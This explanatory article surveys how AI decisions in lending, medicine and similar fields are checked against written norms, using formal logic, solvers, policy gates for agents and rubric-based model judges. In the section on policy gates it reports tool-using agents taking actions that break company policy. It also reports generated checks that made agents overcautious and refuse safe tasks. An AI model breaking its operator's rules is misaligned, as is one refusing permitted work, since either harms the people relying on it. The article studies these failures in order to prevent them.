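# Normative validation and explanation of AI systems in high-stakes domains

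## What it means to validate and to explain an AI decision

Banks, hospitals, welfare offices, employers and courts now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about individual people. The people affected can reasonably want these decisions to follow the rules, and want somebody to be able to account for them. Normative validation means checking whether a system's output, or its pattern of outputs over many cases, meets stated norms. A norm is a standard for what people or organisations ought to do, may do or must not do, such as a law, a professional guideline, an organisation's policy or an ethical principle. Accounting for a decision can mean giving an explanation or a justification. An explanation describes how or why a system produced an output. A justification shows why a decision is right or permissible under a stated norm, regardless of what produced it.

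Most tools said to make "AI decisions" produce recommendations, which a loan officer or a doctor can follow or ignore, as Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. The consequences for the person concerned are still just as serious, and the human who receives the recommendation does not reliably catch bad ones. *PRBench* (2025), which tests language models on professional reasoning, describes the evidence as mixed. Some studies find that AI assistance makes people's decisions more consistent, and others find that it amplifies errors when the recommendation is wrong or too simple.

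Ferreira and Monteiro (2021), in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, call a decision process high-stakes when it may have a significant impact on people's lives. Their contrast is a Netflix recommendation, where a bad choice harms nobody. Five domains recur in the literature:

- Credit: scoring models estimate whether an applicant will default, and Tajouri and colleagues warn that refusals can fall on minorities and poorer applicants and keep them poor.
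- Medicine: systems help to diagnose disease and to rank patients for treatment, including patients waiting for an organ.
- Welfare: agencies have used algorithms to detect benefit fraud and to screen child welfare cases, and *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) notes that investigators found unintended and often biased behaviour in such systems.
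- Hiring: Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, lists automated recruitment among the common uses.
- Courts: risk scores inform decisions about whether a defendant goes free before trial.

### A refused loan

A small case shows how the concepts differ. The case and its rules are invented and do not describe any real lender or any country's law.

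An applicant aged 58, with an income of €2,400 a month, asks for a 10-year loan and has a co-signer aged 50. Loan payments would total €720 a month. The lender's model returns a refusal. The lender also has a written policy with four rules:

- R0: the lender must not refuse unless a listed ground applies.
- R1: it is a ground for refusal that the loan ends after the borrower turns 67.
- R2: R1 does not apply if there is a co-signer under 55.
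- R3: it is a ground for refusal that payments exceed 35% of income.

Under R0, only the listed grounds count, and a high predicted risk of default is not one of them, however accurate the prediction. Because R2 is an exception to R1, reading R1 alone can't settle whether the policy permits this refusal. That depends on all four rules together, and we can leave it open for now.

### Three things "validated" can mean

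A lender that calls its model "validated" may have checked any of several things. *The Social Cost of Artificial Knowledge* (2025), a law-journal article by Daniel Benoliel and Dalit Ken-Dror Feldman, distinguishes functional, empirical and normative validation.

Functional validation tests whether the system works as specified in the setting where people use it. The loan model, for example, should return a result for every complete application, treat the loan term as years rather than months, and give the same answer when a clerk enters the same application twice. Empirical validation tests whether the outputs are accurate. If the model assigns a 20% risk of default to a large group of borrowers, about one in five of them should default. A lender can observe this only for the people it lent to, which makes accuracy harder to establish. Normative validation tests whether the refusal is grounded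 in the policy and whether the policy complies with the law. For instance, a statute on age discrimination might restrict a rule like R1. A refusal could then comply with the lender's policy and still be unlawful, so a validation result means little unless it specifies which norm was used.

Passing one of these tests does not imply passing another. Even if the model's estimate of this applicant's risk is exactly right, the refusal could still lack a listed ground. Conversely, R3 provides a ground for refusing anyone whose payments exceed 35% of income, including people who would have repaid in full.

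The gap is easiest to miss when the model has learned from past decisions. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) distinguishes a model that has learned the statistical regularities of past administrative decisions from one that encodes the principles those decisions should have applied. The two may agree in most cases but differ in edge cases, in new circumstances, and wherever past practice got the law wrong. Suppose a welfare office holds 1,000 old decisions and its staff misapplied the law in 30 of them. A model that reproduces all 1,000, including the 30 mistakes, scores 100% on the usual accuracy test. A model that applied the law correctly throughout would score 97% and appear worse. Further testing against the same records would not reveal the problem, because the test counts the mistaken decisions as correct.

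Some norms are much easier to check than others. Applying R3 takes only a calculation, but nobody can apply "treat applicants fairly" until someone has decided what counts as unfair, and in which circumstances. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, regard this step from abstract principle to concrete, verifiable requirement as a significant gap in current practice. They propose determining and validating the requirements before engineers implement or verify them. That order seems right, because later tests against a precise rule won't reveal that the rule misstates the principle behind it.

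Single outputs and patterns of outputs need separate checks too. R3 gives the lender a ground for refusal but does not require it to refuse. The lender could therefore rely on R3 to refuse applicants from one district and waive it for applicants from another. Each refusal would comply with the policy, so the unequal treatment would show only when someone compared files from both districts.

### Validity and explainability

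A system can be reliable without being understandable, and vice versa. *Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) combines these two properties in a four-cell table. Here, "opaque" means that people cannot follow how a model gets from input to output.

| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Valid-explainable: a linear regression used in inventory management | Valid-opaque: a reliable deep-learning model of financial risk |
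| **Not valid** | Pre-valid explainable: a points-based loan score, written out in full but not yet tested on borrowers | Non-valid opaque: a credit-scoring system that penalises some groups because its data are incomplete or biased |

The untested loan score is an example added here. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel describe that cell in general terms, as systems whose workings people can follow but whose findings remain provisional. They consider such systems unsuitable for high-stakes use and suggest that regulators let developers test them in a "sandbox", a controlled trial with lighter compliance duties. For systems that are both unreliable and opaque, they recommend audits and stress tests before deployment and, in some cases, a ban.

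Their main claim is that where explaining a system is impractical, regulators should demand validation instead, even if the system stays opaque. Explaining a deep-learning system can be expensive and may reduce its accuracy, and a bad explanation can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. They add that this must not become an excuse for opacity, and that developers should still invest in explainability where the cost is reasonable. Their argument is conceptual and draws on regulation and earlier studies. They do not test whether people fare better under validated opaque systems than under explainable ones.

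A more basic difficulty is that *Beyond Explainability* uses "valid" to mean reliable, consistent and robust. It mentions normative validation only in one sentence of its conclusion, which recommends that validation cover "functional, empirical, and normative dimensions". So a loan model that predicts default accurately belongs in the top row of the table even if it turns away people whom the lender's own policy protects. In the credit-scoring example, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel attribute the penalty on certain groups to bad data, which is sometimes the cause. But a group may really default more often, perhaps because lenders have long offered it worse terms. A model that penalised the group would then be accurate, and hence "valid", but might still break the law. The table is useful for separating reliability from intelligibility, but it cannot distinguish lawful systems from unlawful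 ones.

### Explanation without justification, and justification without explanation

"Explanation" has a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) define it as a description, in terms a human can interpret, of how a decision-maker reached a particular conclusion from particular inputs. A general account of how credit scoring works would not qualify. They hold that a useful explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently (or two different-looking cases the same). They illustrate the third question with a bank, which may properly rely on income but should not give it different weight in apparently similar cases.

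In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research from philosophy and psychology, Miller (2018) treats an explanation as the answer to a why-question. He adds that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, though they often leave the alternative unspoken. A loan applicant who asks "why was I refused?" may want to know why they weren't accepted, why they weren't offered a shorter term, or why their neighbour got a loan and they didn't. Each question needs a different answer, and a complete list of causes might not answer any of them.

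A justification, in Miller's wording, explains why a decision is good, and it need not describe how anyone actually arrived at it. The law professor Gillian Hadfield illustrates this in *Explanation and justification* with a loan officer whose brain is scanned while they consider an application. The scan might truthfully show that a certain brain region was instrumental in the refusal, but that would be a cause, not a good or bad reason, and no applicant would accept it as an answer. "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" is a valid justification under the ordinary rules of the market, though it reveals almost nothing about the calculation. Hadfield's examples of invalid justifications include refusing people of a certain race and staff using loan applications as chips in a poker game.

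*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives two examples from medicine. Doctors are justified in giving paracetamol for pain because it has long been used successfully, although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. The second example is a hypothetical algorithm for allocating donated organs. It is simple and transparent, and it weighs all the accepted factors properly, but it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Everybody can understand this algorithm completely, and can therefore see that the penalty has no justification.

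The same distinction applies to the invented loan. An accurate printout showing that the applicant's age raised the risk score more than any other input would explain the refusal, but not establish whether the lender may refuse on that basis. A letter citing R1 would at least offer a justification, sound or not, but would not describe the model, which may never have contained R1 in any form.

Whether a decision can be justified without being explained depends largely on what the norm is about. R1 and R3 concern facts in the file (ages, a term, a payment, an income), so a checker can compare those facts with the rules without examining the model. A rule that race must play no part in the decision concerns the process, and a lender can hardly show that it complied without some evidence of what influenced the output. For norms of that kind, an explanation is part of the evidence for the justification.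 Hadfield likewise writes that people do not want the causal details of a decision except where causation bears on a rule about how to make it.

Writers in the field disagree about how justification relates to explanation. Ferreira and Monteiro found that some treat the two words as synonyms and others treat justification as a separate category. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani, 2021) classes justifications as one type of explanation and uses "deontic" for those that appeal to permissions, obligations and prohibitions. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026), a justification describes the norms and values behind a system's deployment, which shifts attention from individual decisions to the choice to use the system at all. Both levels matter because a lender might justify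 one refusal under its policy but have no good case for letting a model handle applications.

### Who is asking

Gillis and Simons, who write about governing algorithmic decisions, argue that the right form of explanation depends on who is justifying what to whom. Three audiences matter most.

A decision subject is the person a decision is about, such as a loan applicant, patient or jobseeker. Kolářová and Schmude argue that decision subjects mainly need to judge whether an outcome is legitimate and whether to challenge it, and that most technical explanation methods address neither question. One of their examples is a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability and help counsellors choose support measures. A jobseeker with a low rating might learn exactly how the system weighed each characteristic and still not know which principles guided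 its design or whether a wrong rating could do harm.

Professionals who use an AI system's output have to answer for the result. A doctor must defend a diagnosis to colleagues and patients, and a criminal investigator may have to testify in court. Ferreira and Monteiro discuss CheXplain, a prototype that marks the regions of a chest X-ray on which an AI system based its reading. Its intended users were physicians, who often wanted information from outside the image, such as the patient's history or a contrasting X-ray, because they would use it to make their own case for a treatment.

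Auditors and regulators check the system on behalf of others and can use technical detail that would confuse an applicant. Tajouri and colleagues show how much explanations of a refused loan can differ by audience. The applicant's version is a suggestion to earn €100 more a month. The auditor's version cites a minimum score set by regulatory guidelines. The version for the model's developers gives an 84% probability for the denial and includes a warning about frequent errors among applicants under 30 with low but stable incomes. Only the applicant's version gives a next step, and it doesn't address whether the income requirement is fair.

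Not every decision calls for an explanation, because explanations take time. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that newly qualified doctors must explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors mostly need not. They identify three conditions under which society tends to expect an explanation: the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing whether it was wrong would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. The loan refusal meets the first two, since it affects the applicant and the lender could reverse it. The policy's exception for co-signers bears on the third, because the applicant can ask whether it should have applied. A regulator might instead suspect that the lender waives R3 for some borrowers and enforces it against others. The regulator would need different material, because even a clear letter to one applicant cannot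 show whether the lender does this.

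## Checking outputs against written rules with formal logic

A careful clerk could settle the refused loan in a few minutes by reading the lender's four rules alongside the file. A lender with hundreds of rules and thousands of applications a month would rather have a program do it, and formal logic makes this possible. Someone translates the rules into a notation with an exact meaning, and a program then works out whether a particular output complies with them. The check has five steps:

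1. Choose the authoritative text, which means deciding which law, guideline or policy applies, and in which version.
2. Translate that text into formal rules.
3. Extract the facts that the rules mention, such as ages, dates and amounts.
4. Run the check, which tests the output against the rules and the facts.
5. Return a verdict, together with the rules and facts that produced it.

None of these steps requires looking inside the model, so the same check works on decisions from an opaque model, a points score or a human loan officer. Computers have carried out step 4 reliably for decades. Most problems arise in the first three steps, because a program will apply a bad translation or a wrong date without detecting the error.

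### Early attempts

In 1986, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues turned the 1981 act that defines British citizenship into if-then rules that a computer could run (*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*). They observed that much statute law consists of definitions, and this act was a good example.

COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, describes two of the program's design choices that still matter. First, the program treats whatever it cannot establish as false, which logicians call negation as failure. This is safe where an act lists every case in which a term applies, but less safe where a fact is missing from the file. Second, the program leaves vague terms such as "good character" undefined. It prompts the user to say whether the condition holds and takes the answer as a fact.

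In *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI*, Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2018) used the word "normware" for computational artefacts that specify norms, to separate them from the software that performs a task. They explain the separation with the example of a planning program whose goal is to catch as many fish as possible with little effort. The program proposes fishing with bombs, which solves the problem as stated. Somebody with a wider view has to notice the damage and add a constraint. The authors therefore put the norms in a separate layer that reviews the planner's proposals and sends back corrections.

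### Obligations, permissions and exceptions

Ordinary logic deals with statements that are true or false. A norm doesn't fit that mould easily, since "the lender must give reasons" can hold while the lender gives none. Deontic logic therefore adds operators for what ought to be the case. If *p* is some action:

- O(*p*) means that *p* is obligatory.
- F(*p*) means that *p* is forbidden, which is the same as O(not *p*).
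- P(*p*) means that *p* is permitted, which is the same as "not O(not *p*)".

One operator is enough to define the other two. A standard system called KD adds the principle that whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so O(*p*) implies P(*p*). First-order logic, the usual logic of "and", "if" and "all", can't derive "you may submit the assignment" from "you must submit the assignment" unless someone adds the link explicitly. The principle also means that in KD there can't be both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it.

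Many duties depend on a condition, and some depend on the breach of another duty. Suppose the lender must not refuse without a ground and, if it has done so, must reverse the refusal within 30 days. The second duty arises only when the lender has broken the first, and the first remains in force. Logicians call the second a contrary-to-duty obligation and have built special logics to represent such pairs without contradiction.

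The choice of logic affects what a program can prove. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) compared four logics on 103 short reasoning problems, nearly half of them typical of medical ethics. A language model translated the premises, an explanation and the conclusion into formulas, and a theorem prover tried to derive the conclusion. If the prover failed, the model revised the explanation, up to three times. GPT-4o with the deontic logic KD did best, ending with a provable explanation in 77.67% of cases, though a provable explanation can still rest on a false premise. First-order logic produced fewer syntax errors but far fewer proofs overall, although it did best on commonsense problems. The language models tested are now old, so the gap between logics is more informative than the absolute scores.

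Legal rules also have exceptions. In the loan case, learning about the co-signer can cancel a ground for refusal, but in classical logic a new fact never removes a conclusion already drawn. A defeasible rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides it. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses defeasible deontic logic, which combines such rules with operators for obligation, prohibition and permission. When two rules lead to opposite conclusions, the encoder can state which has priority, and the weaker rule's conclusion no longer holds.

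Another kind of rule, the "counts as" rule, connects the raw facts in a file, such as a birth date and an address, to legal categories such as "dependant" or "resident". For example, a child under 18 who lives with the applicant counts as a dependant. Such a rule imposes no duty by itself. R1 and R3 in the lender's policy are "counts as" rules because they only make certain facts count as a ground for refusal, while the prohibition comes entirely from R0.

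### Working the loan case

The policy can now go into defeasible rules. Here `end_age` is the borrower's age in completed years when the loan ends, and `=>` means "normally leads to". (The encoding ignores the odd loan that ends on the 67th birthday itself.)

```
R0:  (always)                      =>  F(refuse)
R1:  end_age >= 67                 =>  age_ground
R2:  cosigner_age < 55             =>  not age_ground
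R3:  payments > 0.35 * income      =>  payment_ground
R0x: age_ground or payment_ground  =>  P(refuse)

Priorities: R2 beats R1; R0x beats R0
```

R0x is the "unless a listed ground applies" part of R0, written as a separate rule. With the facts from the file, a rule engine can produce this proof trace:

1. The applicant is 58 and the loan runs for 10 years, so it ends at age 68. R1 applies and supports an age ground.
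2. The co-signer is 50, so R2 applies. R2 has priority over R1, and no age ground remains.
3. Payments of €720 are 30% of €2,400. R3 needs more than 35%, so there is no payment ground.
4. With neither ground present, R0x does not apply and R0 stands. The policy forbids the refusal.

So the lender's model returned an output that the lender's own policy prohibits.

Many current systems hand the question to a solver instead. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together. The solvers in this section are of a type called SMT, short for "satisfiability modulo theories", which can handle arithmetic as well as logic, and the one that appears most often is Z3. The encoder builds the priorities into the conditions:

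```
end_age = 58 + 10
cosigner_age = 50
payments = 720
income = 2400

age_ground      if and only if  end_age >= 67 and not (cosigner_age < 55)
payment_ground  if and only if  payments > 0.35 * income
refuse          only if         age_ground or payment_ground

refuse = true
```

The last line adds the output under test. The solver finds no way to make all the lines true, so it returns "unsatisfiable". This means the refusal is inconsistent with the policy and the facts taken together.

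It can also return an "unsat core", a subset of the conditions that cannot all be true together. The smallest core here contains the refusal, the three rules, the co-signer's age, the payments and the income. It leaves out the applicant's own age and the length of the loan, because a co-signer of 50 rules out an age ground whatever the applicant's age. The core is a valid proof, but it doesn't show that R1 might have applied. The four-step trace does, so it is the better starting point for a letter to the applicant.

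If someone writes "if" instead of "if and only if" in such an encoding, the solver can treat an age ground as true even though no rule supports it, and the check will find no violation. "If and only if" specifies that the policy's list is complete, which is much the same role that negation as failure played in 1986.

A missing fact can hide a conflict between a decision and the rules. If the clerk left the co-signer's age blank, a program that treats unknowns as false will decide that R2 does not apply and accept the refusal. A solver can choose any value for a blank, so it will pick an age of 60 and also find no conflict. The check should therefore test whether the rules and facts are consistent with there being a ground for refusal, and whether they are also consistent with there being none. If both are possible, the file does not contain enough information to decide the case, and somebody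 has to find out the co-signer's age.

### Letting language models write the rules

Translating written rules into formal logic by hand is slow, and someone has to redo it whenever the text changes. Language models can now draft the formal rules from the text, and this approach is already in commercial use. *VERAFI* (2025), a system for answering financial questions, cites Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks as a practical deployment. VERAFI itself puts the generated rules in the model's prompt as guidance and does not check the finished answer against them. This gives up the main benefit of formal rules, since a model can still break a rule that is in its prompt.

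*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (Hsia, Yu and Jiang, 2026) applied the full pipeline to financial law, using 87 penalty cases from Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission. For each case, a language model identified the legal provisions cited, a search tool added related ones from a database of 3,753, and the model translated the law and the facts into conditions for a solver. The solver first tested whether the legal rules were consistent with one another, then whether the rules, the facts and the statement "no penalty" could all be true together. A conflict in the second test indicated a violation.

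In one case, an insurer's capital was 111% of the amount at risk, which put the insurer in the third of four supervisory levels. The insurer had submitted an improvement plan but not carried it out, and the solver found the violation. A further search for the smallest change to the facts that would remove the penalty returned only one, which was to carry out the plan.

The printed rules give some reason for caution about that advice. At the third level, the insurer must also meet two other conditions, which the encoding labels `person_removed` and `asset_approved`. The listed facts include neither, and the solver can assign any value to a fact that the case description omits, as with the co-signer's blank age in the earlier example. The one-step remedy therefore works only if both conditions already hold, which nobody had established.

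Reviewers judged 75 of the 87 encodings (86.2%) correct at the first attempt, and the model revised the others until they passed. Hsia and colleagues also report 100% accuracy at restoring compliance, against 33% for a language model working alone. The 100% means little, because the solver's own output served as the answer key. The unaided model's weakness looks more real, as it classed 50 of the 63 fixable cases as impossible to fix. The reported hundredfold gain in speed leaves out the roughly 37 seconds the model needed to write each encoding. A larger limitation is that the study cannot show how often the method would wrongly flag a company that had obeyed the law, because the regulator had penalised the company in every case and the system rewrote any encoding that failed to show a violation.

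#### Blocking actions before they happen

A check can also run before an output takes effect, which is useful for agents, meaning language models that operate tools such as booking systems. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a preprint from the company Corners, describes a program that turns a written policy into a gate. A language model reads each clause and proposes rules, choosing conditions from a fixed list that people prepared. It does this five times, and the program keeps only the rules proposed in a majority of runs. Ordinary code then looks for rules that cannot work. When the agent tries to use a tool, the gate allows or blocks the attempt and names the clause responsible. The gate accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the agent can't get past it by claiming that the customer agreed.

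Of 79 rules proposed for an airline, 29 (37%) had defects that would have stopped them working properly, as did 7 of 53 for a retailer. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone. After repairs, rejections and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

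Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They scored the results with separate rules written by hand, because scoring the gate with its own rules would have been circular. On the airline tasks, 66.3% of the agent's state-changing actions, such as cancelling a booking, broke the policy without the gate, compared with 2.6% with it. Completed actions fell from 353 to 116 because the gate refused 226 attempts. The share of tasks completed still rose from 39% to 48%, although the difference was not statistically significant for single attempts. On the retail tasks, the violation rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, with almost no change in the number of actions.

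All three remaining airline violations involved one clause on baggage charges. Of the 40 in retail, 21 fell under two clauses for which the gate had no rule, one of them governing where a refund should go. Adding the missing rules could fix these errors, but someone would first have to notice that they are missing.

#### Checking during the reasoning

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a small checking program for each rule in a policy. The checks run while another model is still reasoning, and any violation goes back to that model as feedback. For example, one retail rule requires refunds for cancelled orders to go to the original payment source. The generated check compares the payment source with the refund target before the refund goes through. A check can return true, false or unknown, which handles missing facts more accurately than treating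 them as false.

With all the customer's information available from the start, Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, scored 32.2% on τ²-bench's telecom tasks without checks. Checks derived from the policy raised this to 42.1%. Bhat and colleagues then studied a few recorded runs and added checks for recurring mistakes, which raised the score to 71.1%. Checks based on each user's request raised it to 87.7%.

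Most of the improvement therefore came from requirements that nobody had derived from the written policy. For example, the policy allowed a data top-up of "at most 2GB", but the benchmark required exactly 2GB. The relevant score for how well a program can enforce a policy as written is 42.1%. The higher scores also measure how well the added checks match what the benchmark's designers had in mind. In a real organisation, the same exercise could usefully expose unwritten rules that staff follow, but someone should then decide whether those rules belong in the policy.

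#### Translating twice

In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) aim to produce tests that show whether an agent follows a procedural manual. To deal with translation errors, they make a model translate the same passage in two ways. In their running example, a company's hardware-buying manual requires staff to use an item from stock if there is one. The first translation is a list of checks for a specific scenario in which the monitor is in stock, so the agent must not create a purchase order. The second is a general model of the procedure, which states when each action is allowed and what it changes.

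Z3 then searches for a sequence of up to 16 actions that satisfies the checks but violates the procedure model. Such a sequence proves that at least one translation is wrong, and a language model proposes a repair. A second search looks for checks that are too strict by finding sequences that the procedure model allows but exactly one check rejects. After up to five rounds of search and repair, and a manual inspection that removed a few more tests, 285 of the 703 generated tests remained. The others may be correct, but their two translations still conflicted or some other problem remained, and nobody reviewed them further.

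Anand and colleagues found no surviving test in which both translations contained the same invented content. This is encouraging, but the same model wrote both translations from the same passage, and the solver cannot detect a misreading that they share. The researchers themselves say that the method does not fully certify compliance with the original document.

### Where the errors come from

Mistranslations are most dangerous when they give the right answer most of the time. For example, an encoder might read R2 as "there is no ground for refusal if a co-signer is under 55". R2 is an exception to R1 only, but this version also makes an exception to R3. If an applicant whose payments would take 60% of their income brought a co-signer under 55, the check would wrongly forbid a refusal. The refused loan would still get the same verdict, so testing on that file would not reveal the mistake.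 *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, points to research on detecting translations that are incorrect but preserve the solver's verdict.

Some mistranslations reverse a rule. A telecom policy in the NOMOS study required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule against sending a payment request while a bill was overdue, which is the only time agents should send one. The rule was well formed, so it passed the structural checks. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had otherwise succeeded.

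*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that checks drafts of formal rules in two ways. A parser rejects drafts that contain contradictions or rules with no effect, and a language model compares each draft with the original wording. Only the comparison checks for errors in meaning, and it relies on the same kind of judgement that produced them.

Even a perfect set of rules will give wrong verdicts if the facts are wrong. If a clerk enters the co-signer's age as 60 instead of 50, R1 stands and the same proof procedure will approve the refusal. How often this happens depends on where the facts come from. Bhat and colleagues found no extraction errors in 14,600 tool calls, but a tool call is already structured data with named fields. Extracting facts from a doctor's free-text notes or a claimant's letter would be much harder, and their result doesn't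 indicate the error rate for such text.

Vague terms are also hard to encode. Suppose the policy allowed refusal where an applicant's income is not "reasonably stable". The encoder could choose a threshold, such as a change of no more than 20% over twelve months, but this would make new policy while appearing to translate the old one. Or the program could ask a person, as the British Nationality Act program did for "good character", but then the formal part of the check would add little to that person's opinion. When Bhat and colleagues generated checks from a vague safety policy, the checks were overly cautious, and the agents became less helpful on tasks they could have completed safely. Vague norms are better left to expert or model judgement.

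A term that looks precise can still be ambiguous. The airline policy requires customers to confirm changes. Yu and colleagues asked a second language model to judge 160 actions and compared its verdicts with those of their hand-written rules. The two agreed about half the time, no better than chance. Many of the disagreements were errors by the language model, which, for example, objected to cabin changes on the grounds that some flights had already been flown when none had. But 24 were over whether one "yes" covers several changes announced together or each change needs its own. Formal logic cannot determine which reading is correct, but the choice greatly affects the measured violation rate. The agent without a gate broke the policy in 66.3% of its actions on the strict reading and in 36.8% on the lenient one.

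Norms can also conflict. If the encoded rules contradict each other outright, no output can satisfy them, and a solver will report a violation for every file, including approvals. This is why Hsia and colleagues test the law for consistency before they add any facts. Some conflicts appear only in particular cases. Suppose the lender adds a rule that it must refuse anyone who has missed a loan payment in the past year. The policy still works for most people, but if an applicant missed a payment and meets none of the listed grounds, the new rule requires a refusal and R0 forbids it. A solver can search for such applicants in advance, which alone is a good reason to use one, but it cannot decide which rule should take priority. Lawyers have principles for this, such as preferring the more specific rule or the later one. Applying them is a legal judgement, and the encoder has to get it from someone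 entitled to make it.

### What a proof establishes

When the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for the refused loan, it proves that the refusal breaks the policy if these formulas express the policy and these numbers describe the applicant. It does not prove either of those assumptions. No formal proof can show that the formulas express the policy, because the policy is written in ordinary language, whose meaning people settle by reading it, arguing about it and sometimes going to court. More generally, Sileno and colleagues noted in 2018 that formal verification of software can prevent implementation errors only as far as the constraints are correctly specified.

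Proofs can reduce the amount that people have to read. In one version of interwhen, the language model uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs, to write a formal statement of the policy, the checking programs, and a proof that each program agrees with the formal statement. A reviewer can then compare the formal statement with the policy without reading the programs. The Lean checks scored 83.8% on the telecom tasks, close to the 87.7% scored by checks that people had validated by hand.

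People are not naturally good at reading formal rules, which limits how well they can review them. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports this problem with the policies that determine who may use which data in a cloud system. On the hardest part of the user study, participants reviewing a change to a policy got it right 39% of the time. With a tool that computes which requests the policy allows and describes them in readable form, accuracy rose to 93%. The paper also reports that language models explain policies fluently but not precisely enough for this job, so asking one for an explanation is no substitute. Access policies are simpler than most statutes, so the 93% may not carry over to statutes.

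The same approach would help with the loan policy. It would be easy to mistakenly encode "after the borrower turns 67" as `end_age > 67`. A borrower aged 57 and a half who takes a 10-year loan will finish paying at 67 and a half, but the formula uses whole years, so it compares 67 with 67 and finds no age ground. A reviewer could easily miss the error in the `>` sign, but would probably object if told in plain words that the rule starts at 68.

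Human review can catch wrong thresholds, reversed rules and overly broad exceptions, especially if reviewers see worked examples near the boundaries. It is less reliable at catching omissions, because nothing on the page points to a missing clause. The hand-written retail rules in the NOMOS study failed to cover two situations properly, and Yu and colleagues discovered this only when they audited their own scoring. After they added the missing rules, the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed.

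Reviewing the encoding also doesn't catch errors in the facts of later cases or remove ambiguity in the source. A reviewer may notice that "confirm" has two readings, but the airline has to choose between them, or a court does if a customer sues. The encoding also has to be updated whenever the policy changes or a court interprets it differently. Until then, the solver will keep producing valid proofs about the old rules.

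## Checking outputs by expert and model judgement

Suppose the lender's policy also requires refusal letters to give "respectful and useful advice". A solver can't test a letter against that phrase, because nobody can list in advance every way of being disrespectful. Hospitals have the same problem with "appropriate care". For norms like these, experts usually write a rubric, a list of specific criteria for a good output. Human raters can then score each output against the rubric, as can a model judge, which is a language model that rates whether another system's output meets a norm.

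### Writing a rubric

An invented rubric for the refusal letter might have four criteria, each worth a number of points:

| Criterion | Points | True of this letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Names the rule behind the refusal | 5 | Yes |
| Explains how to ask for a review | 4 | No |
| Avoids blaming the applicant | 3 | Yes |
| Recommends a high-cost payday lender | −6 | Yes |

The letter earns 5 + 3 − 6 = 2 points out of a possible 12, or 17%. If each criterion were worth one point, including one for not recommending a payday lender, the letter would score two out of four, or 50%. The score therefore depends heavily on the weights, and choosing them is a policy decision, like choosing a threshold for "reasonably stable" income.

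Raters may interpret "respectful" differently, but they will mostly agree on whether a letter names a rule. The drawback of specific criteria is that a letter can meet all of them and still be condescending in a way the rubric's writers didn't foresee.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) presents a benchmark for models that help doctors with patient records. Its instructions for writing rubric criteria would also suit other fields. Each criterion needs a yes-or-no answer, should describe an outcome rather than a step in the process, and should contain the actual value. A response with the wrong number would satisfy "Mentions the creatinine value" (a blood test of kidney function), so the criterion should specify the number, such as 0.9 mg/dL. For safety-critical decisions, one criterion must check that a dangerous recommendation is absent. Where the right conclusion is debatable,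 the criterion should test the reasoning. A language model writes the benchmark's criteria, so its medical mistakes can end up in the rubric.

### A medical benchmark, step by step

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, relied on physicians instead. The researchers work at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and 141 physicians helped them build a benchmark of 2,500 medical cases in 36 specialties. It works as follows:

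1. A physician writes a case or adapts a real one, and a second physician reviews it.
2. Experts attach 30 yes-or-no criteria. Some recur across many cases, such as those on clear communication. About 42% belong to a single case, and these may specify a drug dose or a laboratory threshold.
3. The model under test answers in free text.
4. A model judge, GPT-5.1, receives the case, the answer and one criterion. It returns "true" or "false" with a short reason, and repeats this for all 30 criteria.
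5. A program counts the criteria met and turns the count into a score.

The simplest score, the share of criteria met, ranged from 39.6% to 52.1% across the 11 models tested, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced these three.

Zheng and colleagues prefer a score that gives no credit below a threshold of 10 criteria, so that an answer can't do well by getting a few scattered points right. If an answer meets *s* of the 30 criteria, then:

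```
credit = max(0, s - 9) / 21
```

Meeting nine criteria earns no credit, meeting ten earns 1/21, and meeting thirty earns full credit. The final score is the average credit over all cases, multiplied by 100. The models scored between 17.8 and 32.9.

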